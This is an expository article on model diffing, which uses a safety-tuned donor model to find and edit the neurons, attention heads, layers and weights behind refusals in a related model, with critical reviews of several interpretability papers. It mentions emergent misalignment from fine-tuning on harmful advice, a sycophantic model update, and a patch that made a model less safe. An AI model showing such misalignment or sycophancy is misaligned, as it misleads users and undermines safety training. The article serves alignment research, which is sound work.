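# Using an aligned model to locate and edit behaviour in the original model

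## What does it mean to use an aligned model to find where to edit another?

Developers usually train one language model on a very large body of text, then train copies of it further for particular purposes. Most models are therefore closely related to others, either because one was copied from the other or because both were copied from the same model. Related models can still differ in important behaviours. For example, a model may answer a request for help with a crime while a tuned copy of it refuses. Researchers who have both models can run them side by side, look for the parts of the network that account for the refusal, and then change those parts in the model that answers. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a model does by the computation inside it. Researchers in the field often call comparing related models "model diffing".

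Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, built pairs of this kind from three open models (Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B). They first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model further on example conversations so that it learns to answer in the same way. They then trained a copy of each SFT model by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes two answers to the same prompt and shifts the model's probabilities towards the one people preferred. Here, people had judged the answers for harmlessness. A separate model scored each new answer, with lower scores for safer answers. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the SFT version of Llama-2 averaged 5.0 and its DPO copy averaged −11.0.

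The aligned model in such a pair is the donor, and the model that researchers want to edit is the recipient. The donor can be the older model. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) starts from an ordinary chat model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and trains three copies of it on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. Models trained this way can develop emergent misalignment, which is bad behaviour that spreads well beyond the subject of the training data. Here the original model is the natural donor. A fourth copy, trained on benign medical advice, serves as a control.

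### The parts of a model that can be swapped

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At each token, a long list of numbers called the residual stream passes through a series of layers. Each layer adds to the stream through its attention heads and the neurons in its multilayer perceptron (MLP). An attention head brings in information from earlier tokens. An MLP neuron computes a single number from the stream at the current token and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to that number. Because both add to the stream, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, treat heads and neurons alike as units that write into one shared space.

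A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular text, and its weights are the numbers set by training, which stay the same from text to text. If neuron *i* has activation *aᵢ* and its weights give it the output vector *vᵢ*, an MLP layer adds the sum of the products *aᵢvᵢ* to the residual stream. Fine-tuning can change every weight, or it can freeze the original weights and learn a much smaller update that is added to them. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which was used to train the emergent-misalignment models above, is a widely used method of the second kind.

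### Patching within one model, and between two

Ordinary activation patching uses one model and two prompts. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs. First, the model processes a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", while the researcher stores its activations. Second, it processes a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". Third, it processes the corrupted prompt again while the researcher replaces one component's activation with the value from the clean run. If the model now answers "Paris", that component carried information that decided the answer. Repeating the third run for every head or layer shows where that information is.

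Which components patching finds depends on the prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that deal with which politician is meant, but misses those that would do the same thing for both, such as whatever makes the answer a country. The paper also separates two questions that beginners confuse, though answering one doesn't answer the other. Putting clean values into a corrupted run tests whether those values are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while putting corrupted values into a clean run tests whether the original values were necessary for it.

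In cross-model patching, both models process the same prompt, and the researcher overwrites chosen activations in the recipient with the donor's. The resulting run combines computation from both models. Patching a single neuron changes the recipient's residual stream by (*aᵢ* of the donor minus *aᵢ* of the recipient) times the recipient's own *vᵢ*.

Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) named the method and reported an early success with it in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They tested whether models could remember which of seven boxes held which object. Llama-7B answered 66% of the questions correctly, and Goat-7B, a version of Llama-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic, answered 82% correctly. One group of attention heads fetches the name of the object, and when the researchers copied that group's outputs from Goat into Llama, Llama's accuracy rose to Goat's level.

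A donor activation in a late layer already reflects everything the donor computed in the layers below. Heimersheim and Nanda make this point about single models, and it holds for pairs too. Copying a late neuron's activation from the donor can restore a refusal even though training made the decisive change in a much earlier layer. Weight grafting, which copies the donor's weights instead of its activations, can test where training made the change.

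### The procedure in five steps

1. Choose the pair. The models need the same architecture and a behaviour in which they clearly differ, on prompts whose answers someone can score.
2. Contrast them. The researcher runs both on the same text and records the activations, or subtracts one set of weights from the other.
3. Rank the components, by how much they differ or by an estimate of how much the difference matters. Chen and colleagues ranked neurons by the typical size of the gap between their activations in the SFT and DPO models and kept the top 20,000, which was 5.7% of all neurons in Llama-2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma.
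4. Test the top of the list by intervention. For long answers this means patching at every token: run the donor on the text so far, store its values, run the recipient with those values in place, append the token it produces, and start again.
5. Edit the recipient. A patch lasts only as long as the donor runs alongside, so a permanent change needs new weights, a vector that the model always adds to its activations, or further training confined to the components on the list.

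A claim that particular components carry a behaviour is a localisation. The evidence for it comes from the patching in step four, because a neuron can change a great deal in training without affecting refusal. However, patching enough neurons always restores the donor's performance, because the hybrid has by then become the donor. A localisation is therefore informative only if the set of neurons is small and other sets of the same size do not work equally well. Chen and colleagues tested random sets of 20,000 neurons, spread over the layers in the same proportions as the identified set, and found that patching them had no effect on safety.

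### The recovery fraction

To compare results across models and tests, researchers express the effect of a patch as a share of the gap between the two models:

recovery fraction = (patched score − recipient score) / (donor score − recipient score)

Suppose the recipient answers 20% of harmful prompts safely, the donor 80%, and the patched recipient 65%. The patch closes 45 points of the 60-point gap, so the recovery fraction is 45/60, or 0.75. The fraction is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if it closes the whole gap. It is negative if the patch makes the recipient less safe, and above 1 if the patched recipient is safer than the donor. Zhang and Nanda use the same normalisation for a single model, with the corrupted run at 0 and the clean run at 1, and Sun and colleagues apply it to pairs of models.

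Chen and colleagues report that patching recovers over 90% of the DPO model's safety, but the figure can be lower once the recipient's score is subtracted. On BeaverTails, one of their four sets of harmful prompts, patched Gemma scored −12.6 against the donor's −13.6, a plain ratio of 93%. But unpatched Gemma already scored −8.2, so the patch closed only 81% of the gap. The formula gives the following results for all the average costs they report for SFT recipients.

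| Recipient | BeaverTails | RedTeam | HarmBench | JailBreakLLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.02 | 1.04 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

These are large effects for a few per cent of the neurons, though a fifth or more of the gap usually remains on HarmBench and JailBreakLLMs.

The fraction is unreliable when the donor and recipient score almost the same, because the denominator is then tiny and noise can produce any value. It also measures only the behaviour that the test scores, so a patched model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would score very well on a test containing only harmful prompts.

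### Why the two models should be relatives

Copying the activation of neuron 500 from one model into neuron 500 of another makes sense only if the two neurons have similar functions. There is no reason to expect this in unrelated models. Shuffling the neurons within a layer, each with its weights, leaves the model's output unchanged, so a neuron's number doesn't determine its function. The random initial weights determine which neuron develops which function during training.

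In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five versions of GPT-2-medium, trained on the same data from different random starting values, to find neurons that respond to the same text across versions. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one version, about 1.3%, had a close counterpart in the others. The share for the smaller GPT-2 was about 4%. These shared neurons seem to be important. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that switching them off alters the model's predictions, while switching off all the rest changes little. But a counterpart can be at any position, so a method that copies by neuron number would miss it.

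Neurons at the same index mostly keep their role between a base model and the models fine-tuned from it. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) identifies three neurons that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct cannot function without. Masking the same three in its base model raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 5.50 to 51,351. This is an extreme case, because these neurons support language as a whole rather than one behaviour. The match is looser for narrower functions. *CRANE* (2026) finds neurons in the Llama-2-7B base model that matter for a specific language. Switching off the same neurons in the chat version still harms performance in that language, which the paper interprets as partial preservation of their influence rather than a fixed identity.

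Two models can store the same knowledge in the same place but encode it differently. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) mapped where Llama-3.1-8B and its Instruct descendant hold facts about cities, numbers and translations, and the two maps correlated at 0.98 or higher on every dataset. Yet activations patched from the base model into the descendant nearly always worked, while those patched the other way often failed. This complicates the method, which most often copies activations from a tuned model into an untuned one. *Representational Inertia* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) also found that transfer from base to tuned models works well. Tuned models turn their ancestor's activations into fluent text, although they were not trained to do so.

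How the donor was tuned also matters. Chen and colleagues chose (IA)³, which only rescales activations and leaves the underlying weights alone, so that each neuron would keep its meaning. They say they don't know how full fine-tuning would affect their result. Prakash and colleagues found that activations from a fully fine-tuned model worked in the ancestor as well as those from Goat, a LoRA model, though this evidence covers only attention heads on one task. At the least, the two models must divide text into the same tokens and have the same shape. *Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) states this condition before patching a tuned Llama-3.2-1B into its base one layer at a time.

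### In what sense the donor is an oracle

The donor provides the value that each component takes, at every token, in a model that refuses, so nobody has to design a target or guess how strongly a neuron should fire, which would otherwise be hard.

However, the comparison does not show which of those values matter for refusing. In ordinary patching, the researcher writes both prompts and knows how they differ. Here, training produced the differences, and no one has a full list of them. Training Goat on arithmetic, for example, also made it better at tracking which objects are in which boxes. A model tuned to refuse may likewise have picked up a new tone or a new layout for its answers, and these changes appear in the comparison alongside the one the researcher wants to find. Sun and colleagues explicitly do not assume that their two models differ only in the ability under study.

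The ranking in step three produces candidates, and only the intervention in step four shows whether they affect the model's behaviour. Inspecting the candidates can't establish this. When Chen and colleagues examined which words their top safety neurons promote, they found food words, conjunctions and closing brackets, but nothing about safety.

### Why not deploy the donor?

This method requires an aligned model, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation. If a safe related model already exists, it seems perverse to analyse that model to fix the unsafe one instead of using it directly.

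Sometimes the recipient can do things that the donor cannot. A company may tune a chat model on its own specialised records and then find that the model refuses less reliably. Going back to the original would restore the refusals but lose the specialisation. Sharma and Trivedi have evidence that the unwanted change can be reduced without losing all of the tuned behaviour. In models with emergent misalignment, they replaced the activations at a single layer with those of the models' clean ancestor. The misalignment receded while some of the narrow tuned behaviour remained, though anyone who relies on this would have to measure how much was lost. The swap alone does not show where the misalignment is located because, as they point out, the later layers may simply be unable to overcome the ancestor's representation.

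One could also give the recipient the same safety training the donor had, but a located edit might be smaller and disturb the model less. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) updated only a very sparse set of neurons during fine-tuning. They matched or beat full fine-tuning on the target task and better preserved other abilities. This supports sparse edits in general more than using a donor to locate them, since they chose neurons by their activity across tasks in one model, without a donor.

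Many researchers make these edits to understand what tuning changed rather than to produce a model for deployment. Prakash and colleagues put a few of Goat's heads into Llama-7B to learn whether tuning builds new machinery or improves the old, and found that it mostly improves the old. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, have a more practical aim. OpenAI once released an update that made its model extremely sycophantic, and they suggest that comparing it with the previous version might have caught the problem before release. Locating behaviour can also help explain a trade-off. Chen and colleagues found that training for safety and training for helpfulness rely on many of the same neurons at different activations. When they patched some 15,000 shared neurons in a safety-tuned Llama-2 with values from a helpfulness-tuned one, the model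 became more helpful and less safe.

If the aim is only to have a safe model in service and the recipient has no skill that the donor lacks, the objection holds. In the pairs built by Chen and colleagues, for example, the complete DPO model was safer than the patched SFT model on HarmBench and JailBreakLLMs in all three families. It also predicted ordinary text about as well, with a perplexity of 5.5 against 5.4 for Llama-2, 5.3 for both versions of Mistral, and 7.9 against 7.6 for Gemma. The patched model is also more expensive to serve, because the DPO model must run beside it for every token.

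## How does comparing activations point to neurons and attention heads?

When two related models run on the same text, they can differ in the activation of every neuron at every token, and Llama-2-7B has 352,256 MLP neurons. Researchers need a rule for choosing a short list of candidates and a test of whether those candidates matter. Chen and colleagues supplied both for single neurons in 2024. Other researchers have compared attention heads and whole layers in a similar way, but larger components are harder to interpret.

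### Scoring the neurons

Chen and colleagues gave their SFT model 200 prompts from HH-RLHF-Harmless, a collection of conversations in which people try to draw harmful replies from a model. The SFT model wrote up to 256 tokens in answer to each. The researchers then ran both the SFT and the DPO model over these same prompts and answers, and recorded every neuron's activation at the positions where the model predicts the next token of the answer. This gave them about 40,000 pairs of values per neuron. A neuron's change score is the root mean square of the gap between the two values:

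*Sᵢ* = √[ (1/*N*) Σ (*aᵢ* in the recipient − *aᵢ* in the donor)² ]

The sum runs over all *N* answer tokens. Because the differences are squared, positive and negative ones cannot cancel, and rare large differences count heavily. A neuron that differs by 0.1 at every token scores 0.1, as does one that differs by 1 at one token in a hundred and by 0 at the rest. So a neuron that matters only at the start of a refusal can still rank high.

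Both models have to process the same answer. If each wrote its own, one might begin "Sure, here are" and the other "I'm sorry", and most neurons' activations would differ because the words differed. The drawback is that the donor processes an answer it would probably not have written. Chen and colleagues checked whether this matters by using the DPO model's answers instead, and by comparing other pairs of models. The method worked in every case, and worked best when they compared the donor with the model they meant to patch, on that model's own answers. Activations at the prompt tokens gave less stable results than activations at the answer tokens, except in Gemma, and they could not explain why Gemma differed.

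The scores are very uneven. Only 876 neurons in Llama-2 scored above 0.1, and the cut-off for the top 20,000 was about 0.035 in all three models. The score doesn't account for the length of a neuron's output vector *vᵢ*, so a neuron with a large activation gap and a very short vector can rank above one that affects the residual stream more.

### Why the training method matters

(IA)³ leaves the underlying weights unchanged and learns one multiplier *lᵢ* for each neuron, which changes the activation *aᵢ* to *lᵢaᵢ*. Each neuron therefore responds to the same pattern in the residual stream in both models and adds the same vector, only more or less strongly. Chen and colleagues applied (IA)³ only to the MLP layers, for both the SFT and the DPO stage. In Llama-2, this trained 0.005% as many parameters as full fine-tuning would. The resulting donor was fairly safe, scoring −11.8 on BeaverTails,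 compared with −13.97 for Meta's own chat version of Llama-2 (lower is safer).

A neuron's activation can still differ between the two models because its own multiplier changed or because multipliers in lower layers changed the stream that reaches it. The change score does not separate these two causes.

The choice of (IA)³ also limits what the experiment can show. Training could not alter the attention heads or add neurons, so anything that made the donor safer had to act through existing MLP neurons. Chen and colleagues conclude that safety neurons are already common in pre-trained models and that alignment uses them, but it is hard to see how they could have found anything else with this training method. Their finding that the effect is sparse is more informative, because (IA)³ does not force the effect to concentrate in 5% of the neurons.

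### Patching every token of an answer

A refusal runs to many tokens, and a model can start refusing and then comply. Chen and colleagues therefore patched token by token, as described earlier, so that the donor's values always reflect what the hybrid has written so far. They call this dynamic activation patching. The hybrid wrote up to 128 tokens for each of 200 prompts per test set, always choosing the most probable next token.

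Answers became gradually safer as the researchers patched more neurons in order of change score. They also patched blocks of 20,000 neurons from further down the ranking, and the effect fell off rapidly. This is a stricter control than the random sets described earlier, because neurons just below the cut-off also differ between the two models, though less. The researchers also trained five SFT and DPO models from different random seeds, and the resulting sets of neurons overlapped by more than 95%, so the selection depends little on the particular training run.

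However, dynamic patching can make a component look more important than it is. Once the hybrid has written "I'm sorry, but I can't", the recipient would probably finish the refusal without the patch. A patch that matters only for the first few tokens could therefore produce a whole safe answer. Researchers could check for this by removing the patch after the opening words and comparing the results.

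### How much the patch restores

Patching works less well on the untuned base model than on the SFT model. Chen and colleagues chose the neurons by comparing the SFT and DPO models, so the selection doesn't account for what supervised tuning had already changed. On BeaverTails, patching moved the base version of Llama-2 from 2.2 to −7.2, while the donor scored −11.8. The patch closed 9.4 points of the 14.0-point gap, a recovery fraction of 0.67, compared with 1.02 for the SFT version.

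*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2025), a later revision of the paper, reports recovery fractions directly. In each cell of the table below, the first number comes from the average costs in the 2024 version and the second is the revised figure.

| Recipient | BeaverTails | RedTeam | HarmBench | JailBreakLLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base | 0.67 / 0.56 | 0.64 / 0.65 | 0.67 / 0.63 | 0.81 / 0.78 |
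| Llama-2-7B, SFT | 1.02 / 1.01 | 1.04 / 1.01 | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.80 / 0.73 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.66 / 0.71 | 0.62 / 0.63 | 1.32 / 1.34 | 1.01 / 1.03 |
| Mistral-7B, SFT | 0.97 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.80 | 0.82 / 0.74 | 0.74 / 0.75 |
| Gemma-7B, SFT | 0.81 / 0.96 | 0.67 / 0.84 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.77 / 0.89 |

The revision also adds a fourth model, Qwen2.5-3B, whose SFT version recovered between 0.68 and 0.83. The main result still holds, but the headline figure of "over 90%" describes only the SFT recipients on BeaverTails, the set the researchers used to choose 20,000 neurons, and even there Qwen reached only 0.83. On the other three test sets, only one of the twelve revised results for SFT recipients is above 0.90.

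With the patch, Mistral's base model became safer than the donor on HarmBench. Supervised tuning had made Mistral less safe on those prompts, raising its cost score from −1.1 to 3.7, before DPO lowered it to −6.1. This chat training probably made the model more willing to comply with any request, including harmful ones. The base model never had that training, so the patch had less of that willingness to counteract.

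The researchers selected the neurons on HH-RLHF-Harmless, but the patch also worked on four other collections, one of which consists of jailbreaks, prompts that people wrote to get around a model's refusals. This suggests that the neurons do something more general than respond to the wording of the selection prompts. Selecting with safety prompts did find more effective neurons than selecting with prompts about other tasks, but many of the neurons also matter for helpfulness.

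### What later work changed

Some earlier researchers argued that DPO reduces toxicity by weakening a small group of "toxic neurons", whose outputs promote offensive words. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2-Medium. The toxic neurons accounted for 2.5% to 24% of the reduction, depending on the model. The rest came from the combined effect of activation shifts across all the MLP neurons.

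This does not directly contradict the safety-neuron result, because Chen and colleagues picked neurons by how much their activations changed, regardless of which words they promote, and a set chosen that way can capture far more of the effect. But it does weaken one of their controls. If the effect were spread evenly over all of Llama-2's neurons, a random 5.7% would close about 6% of the gap, which would be hard to tell from noise. So the failure of the random sets does not show that the other 94% contribute nothing. Those neurons may account for part of the gap that remains on HarmBench and JailBreakLLMs, which is usually a fifth or more of the original.

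Studies that define safety neurons differently find them in different places. In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed neurons to identify those a model consistently needs to handle harmful requests. They found most of these neurons in the attention layers, and found that the first several layers contribute most to safety. Chen and colleagues looked only at MLP neurons and found safety neurons mainly in the deep layers of Llama-2 and Mistral, but mostly in the first and last layers of Gemma.

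Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. Removing a neuron from an aligned model tests whether it is necessary, while patching tests whether the donor's values are sufficient. Removal can miss neurons that matter because other parts of the network sometimes compensate for them. Patching misses any neuron that has the same activation in both models, however essential it is, because copying an identical value changes nothing.

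The revised version of *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* also patched sets of neurons that two other methods had selected, one of them SN-Tune, which Zhao and colleagues developed. Most of these sets had recovery fractions between about −0.1 and 0.3, far below those of the neurons with high change scores. But the test favours neurons that differ between donor and recipient, which are the ones the change score selects. The low fractions therefore show that the other sets restore little safety when patched, but not that an aligned model could do without them.

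*Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) identifies safety neurons for individual languages and checks their role in refusals by both activating and suppressing them. It then finds a small subset of these neurons that the languages share.

### Attention heads in the box task

Prakash and colleagues worked in a different order. Before comparing any models, they mapped how Llama-7B keeps track of which object is in which box. A typical prompt lists seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and so on) and ends with "Box F contains the". For each prompt they made a scrambled version with other objects, labels and a different question. They then used path patching, which overwrites only the signal that travels from one head to another. If the scrambled signal lowered the probability of the right answer, the connection mattered. Working backwards from the output, they found 90 heads,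 then dropped those that added less than 1% to performance. This left 72, which pass information along in four steps:

1. "Structure Reader" heads act at the first mention of the box label and collect information from the words around it.
2. "Position Detector" heads act at the label in the question and pick up the position of the right object in the list.
3. "Position Transmitter" heads bring that position to the last token.
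4. "Value Fetcher" heads use the position to find the object and copy its name into the answer.

The researchers established the last three roles by patching between prompts that differed in one respect, such as the position of the object. They inferred the first role only from which tokens those heads draw on.

One experiment tested whether tuned models use the same heads by replacing the outputs of all other heads with their average values and leaving the MLPs running.

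| Model | Further training | Whole model | Only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, full fine-tuning | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of heads of the same size scored 1% or less. The tuned models evidently rely on the same heads, and in the two arithmetic models those heads alone do better than all of Llama. However, they don't account for all of the tuned models' performance. The same search in Goat and FLoat found 175 heads in each, including nearly all of the original 72. The added heads do the same jobs as the original ones.

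The Value Fetchers are the heads whose outputs, copied from Goat, raised Llama's accuracy to Goat's level. Copying their outputs from FLoat closed that gap too, and copying only the Position Transmitter heads' outputs brought a substantial gain. Prakash and colleagues have better evidence than the safety-neuron experiments that tuning improves an existing mechanism, because full fine-tuning could change any weight in FLoat and still left the mechanism in place. But they studied only one task, which Llama could already do two times out of three. A behaviour that the recipient hardly shows, such as refusing, might need a mechanism that the recipient lacks.

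The Value Fetcher result also doesn't show which step training improved. These heads come last in the chain, so copying their output would close the gap even if training had improved only the first step. Copying the output of the Position Transmitter heads closed part of the gap, which suggests that some of the improvement arises earlier. The researchers suspect that the improvement comes both from the added heads and from better encoding in the shared ones.

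### Patching whole layers

Chaudhury compared the base version of Llama-3.2-1B with its Instruct version one layer at a time. The test used 80 prompts, each with two responses, one of which people had preferred. Instead of letting the model write, it measured how much more probable the model finds the preferred response:

Δ log *p* = log *p*(preferred | prompt) − log *p*(rejected | prompt)

Replacing one layer's hidden states in the base model with those of the Instruct model raised this margin, mostly in the middle layers. Patching the base model's hidden states into the Instruct model changed little, and random noise had almost no effect. When Chaudhury blended the two models' activations, the margin rose with the Instruct model's share. Chaudhury concludes from these results that alignment is localised in the middle of the network.

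The patches give weaker support for this than they seem to. Replacing a layer's whole hidden state is equivalent to running the donor up to that layer and the recipient afterwards, so a peak at layer 8 does not show that layer 8 itself causes the effect. For the same reason, a patch at the final layer should give almost exactly the donor's output. If late patches had little effect, then the donor hardly beat the recipient on this measure, and the middle-layer patches pushed the recipient past the donor. Recovery fractions would show whether this happened, but the paper reports only the raw shifts.

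A second analysis tested whether the distance between the two models' activations at each layer predicts the gain from patching. It used LASSO, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero. Only layer 8 kept a nonzero coefficient, and Chaudhury treats this as confirmation. But the coefficient is negative (−0.18), so the gain was smaller for prompts on which the models differed more at layer 8. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the difference at layer 8 carries the alignment. LASSO also tends to keep only one of several predictors that rise and fall together, as the distances at neighbouring layers probably do.

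Chaudhury found the main directions along which the donor's activations vary at layer 9, then patched in only the part of the activations that lies along the top four. The mean effect was 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full patch, which suggests that a very simple change is enough to shift the margin. However, the four directions come from the donor's activations rather than from the difference between the two models, so they may mostly describe things that both models do. Chaudhury also reports their share of the variance inconsistently, as about 15% in one place and 98.6% in another.

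The study covers one pair of small models. The donor model was instruction-tuned and the base model was not, and instruction tuning trains a model to answer questions and follow a chat format as well as to respect preferences. The study's "preference" layers may therefore have as much to do with answering like an assistant as with being safe. Chaudhury acknowledges that other architectures and more varied prompts could give different results.

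### When a component only passes on a signal

A successful patch of a neuron, head or layer does not show whether training changed that component directly or only changed the input it receives. Suppose an early neuron E responds to harmful requests, and a late neuron L promotes a refusal whenever E is strongly active. Training strengthens E but does not modify L. On a harmful request, both neurons are now much more active in the donor than in the recipient, so both have high change scores. Patching E into the recipient activates L and produces a refusal. Patching L alone also produces a refusal.

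Each patch has a recovery fraction of 1, although training changed only one of the two neurons. The fractions add up to 2, so they cannot be shares of the total effect. Individual patches can also miss neurons that matter. If a refusal requires two neurons to be active at once, patching both recovers the full effect but patching either alone recovers none of it, so ranking neurons by their individual effects would miss the pair.

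The difference matters when editing the recipient. Copying L's weights from the donor would change nothing, because L has the same weights in both models. Forcing L to be active all the time would make the recipient refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because E distinguishes between them. This problem stays hidden while the donor runs alongside the recipient, because the donor recomputes at every token whether L should be active.

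The deep safety neurons in Llama-2 and Mistral could be of either kind. Chen and colleagues found that a simple classifier could predict whether the answer would be harmful with 79.4% accuracy (76.2% in the revised paper) from the activations of 1,500 safety neurons at the last token of the prompt. Information about harm is therefore present before the answer begins. This fits the idea that earlier layers detect the danger and later neurons respond to it, but it does not show which of them training changed. One could check this directly in their models, because (IA)³ stores its changes as one multiplier per neuron. If a neuron has a high change score but an almost unchanged multiplier, most of its difference must come from the layers below.

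## How can copied weights show where the change was written?

Activation patching shows where a behaviour becomes visible in a network, which may not be where training wrote the change. For example, patching neuron L produced a refusal although training had changed only E. Copying weights distinguishes the two places, because it can have an effect only where the models' weights differ.

Weight grafting has a simple general form:

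*θ*(grafted) = *θ*(recipient) + *γ* ⊙ (*θ*(donor) − *θ*(recipient))

Here *θ* is the list of a model's weights, *γ* is a mask that assigns 0 or 1 to each weight, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A mask of all zeros gives the recipient, and a mask of all ones gives the donor. Researchers look for a mask with few ones that transfers most of the behaviour. Unlike a patched model, the grafted model can run without the donor.

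### Searching for the mask

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this search in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a model with about 100 million weights, on 13 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of fine-tuned weights that would work when copied into the original model.

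There are too many possible masks to try them all, so they let each entry vary smoothly between 0 and 1 and adjusted the entries by gradient descent. They started from the weights that fine-tuning had changed most and took 100 steps to reduce the grafted model's errors on the task. With 4,096 training examples per class, masks covering at most 0.01% of the weights (fewer than 8,500) kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy on every task they tested.

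That figure is a ratio of accuracies, which overstates how much the graft recovers. On QNLI, a task about whether a sentence answers a question, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 84.7%, a ratio of 96%. If the original model could only guess between the two answers, it would score 50%, and the recovery fraction would be 34.7/38.0, or 0.91, which is still high for so few weights.

Choosing the weights that had changed most, instead of using the search, worked much worse at small sizes. A large change in a weight is therefore a poor sign that the weight matters.

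But the result depends on how the donor was trained. Panigrahi and colleagues used plain stochastic gradient descent in most experiments. When they switched to AdamW, the more usual optimiser for language models, they found no small mask that worked unless they also penalised the total movement of the weights during fine-tuning. Small masks did work without the penalty in a model they trained on eight tasks at once with AdamW. So a compact set of weights may exist in one donor and not in another that behaves the same way.

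The search is also a kind of training, since it uses labelled examples to pick a few thousand weights out of 100 million. A good mask proves that a small sufficient set exists, but not that the donor relies on that set alone.

### A yardstick inside the model

Classification gives one answer that is easy to score. For long answers, a researcher would have to generate and grade text for every component tested, and the grades would often be too noisy to show the effect of one neuron. Sun and colleagues therefore developed Weight Patching, which measures a graft's effect along a direction inside the model. They compare base Llama models with their instruction-tuned versions on instructions such as writing the whole answer in capital letters.

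They build the direction, which they call an anchor, as follows:

1. Run the donor on prompts that contain the instruction and on the same prompts without it. At one fixed token position, subtract the second residual stream from the first, and average the differences over several hundred pairs.
2. Do this at each layer, and add each resulting direction to the base model's activations while it answers. Keep the layer at which this does most to make the base model follow the instruction. It was layer 17 in Llama-3.2-3B (which has 28 layers), layer 20 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 27 of 40 in Llama-2-13B.
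3. Score any model on a new prompt by how similar its residual stream at that layer and position is to the direction. Call this score *F*.

The effect of grafting a component *c* is then the average, over prompts, of

[*F*(recipient with the donor's weights for *c*) − *F*(recipient)] / [*F*(donor) − *F*(recipient)]

This score is the recovery fraction computed on an internal state instead of behaviour. A component that scores 0.1 closes a tenth of the gap between the models along the anchor. The division happens prompt by prompt, so a prompt on which the two models nearly agree can distort the average.

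A component above the anchor layer can't affect the anchor, so for those layers Sun and colleagues measured how close a graft brings the recipient's next-token probabilities to the donor's.

The anchor is only useful if adding it to the base model produces the behaviour. Only six tasks in IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, passed this test. They were avoiding commas, adding a title, dividing the answer into sections, wrapping it in quotation marks, highlighting sections and writing in capitals. The directions for the remaining tasks were too weak. All six concern the form of an answer, so the results that follow are evidence about formatting rules. It is still unknown whether refusal works the same way.

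### Which weights move with a head or a neuron

In recent Llama models, an MLP neuron has three sets of weights. Two of them, the gate weights *gᵢ* and the up weights *uᵢ*, each take a reading of the incoming residual stream *x*, and the product of the readings gives the activation:

*aᵢ* = SiLU(*x* · *gᵢ*) × (*x* · *uᵢ*)

SiLU is a smooth function that is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input for large positive ones. The third set is the output vector *vᵢ*. Weight Patching copies all three, so both the neuron's response and its output come from the donor.

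An attention head has four sets of weights. The query weights determine what the head looks for, the key weights determine which earlier tokens match, the value weights determine what the head takes from those tokens, and the output weights determine what it adds to the residual stream. Weight Patching copies only the query and output weights. In many recent models, several heads share key and value weights, so copying those would also change the other heads that share them. For example, Llama-3.2-3B has 24 heads per layer but only 8 sets of key and value weights.

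This is a reasonable choice, but it gives a low score to a head whose value weights carry the change. Such heads may not be rare. In RoBERTa, the masks that Panigrahi and colleagues learned fell mostly on attention value weights, the first layer of the MLPs, and the parameters that rescale activations between steps. Of these, Weight Patching can detect only the MLP weights.

### Estimating the effect without running every graft

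Llama-2-13B has 552,960 MLP neurons. Grafting them one at a time took about 20 days on three graphics cards. Sun and colleagues therefore also use a first-order estimate, which multiplies each weight's difference between the models by the gradient of the anchor score:

estimated effect of *c* = average over prompts of [ Σ (*θₚ* in the donor − *θₚ* in the recipient) × ∂*F*/∂*θₚ* ] / [*F*(donor) − *F*(recipient)]

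The sum runs over the weights *p* in the component. The gradient ∂*F*/∂*θₚ*, computed in the recipient, is the rate at which the anchor score changes with weight *p*. A single backward pass gives the gradient for every weight, so the amount of computation hardly depends on the number of components.

The table shows how many of the top-ranked components the estimate shares with the exact test, averaged over the six tasks.

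| Recipient | Top 20 heads shared | Top 1,000 neurons shared | Exact test of neurons | Estimate for neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66% | 80% | 25 hours | 6 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 53% | 5.6 days | 5 seconds |
| Llama-2-13B | 66% | 49% | 20 days | 28 seconds |

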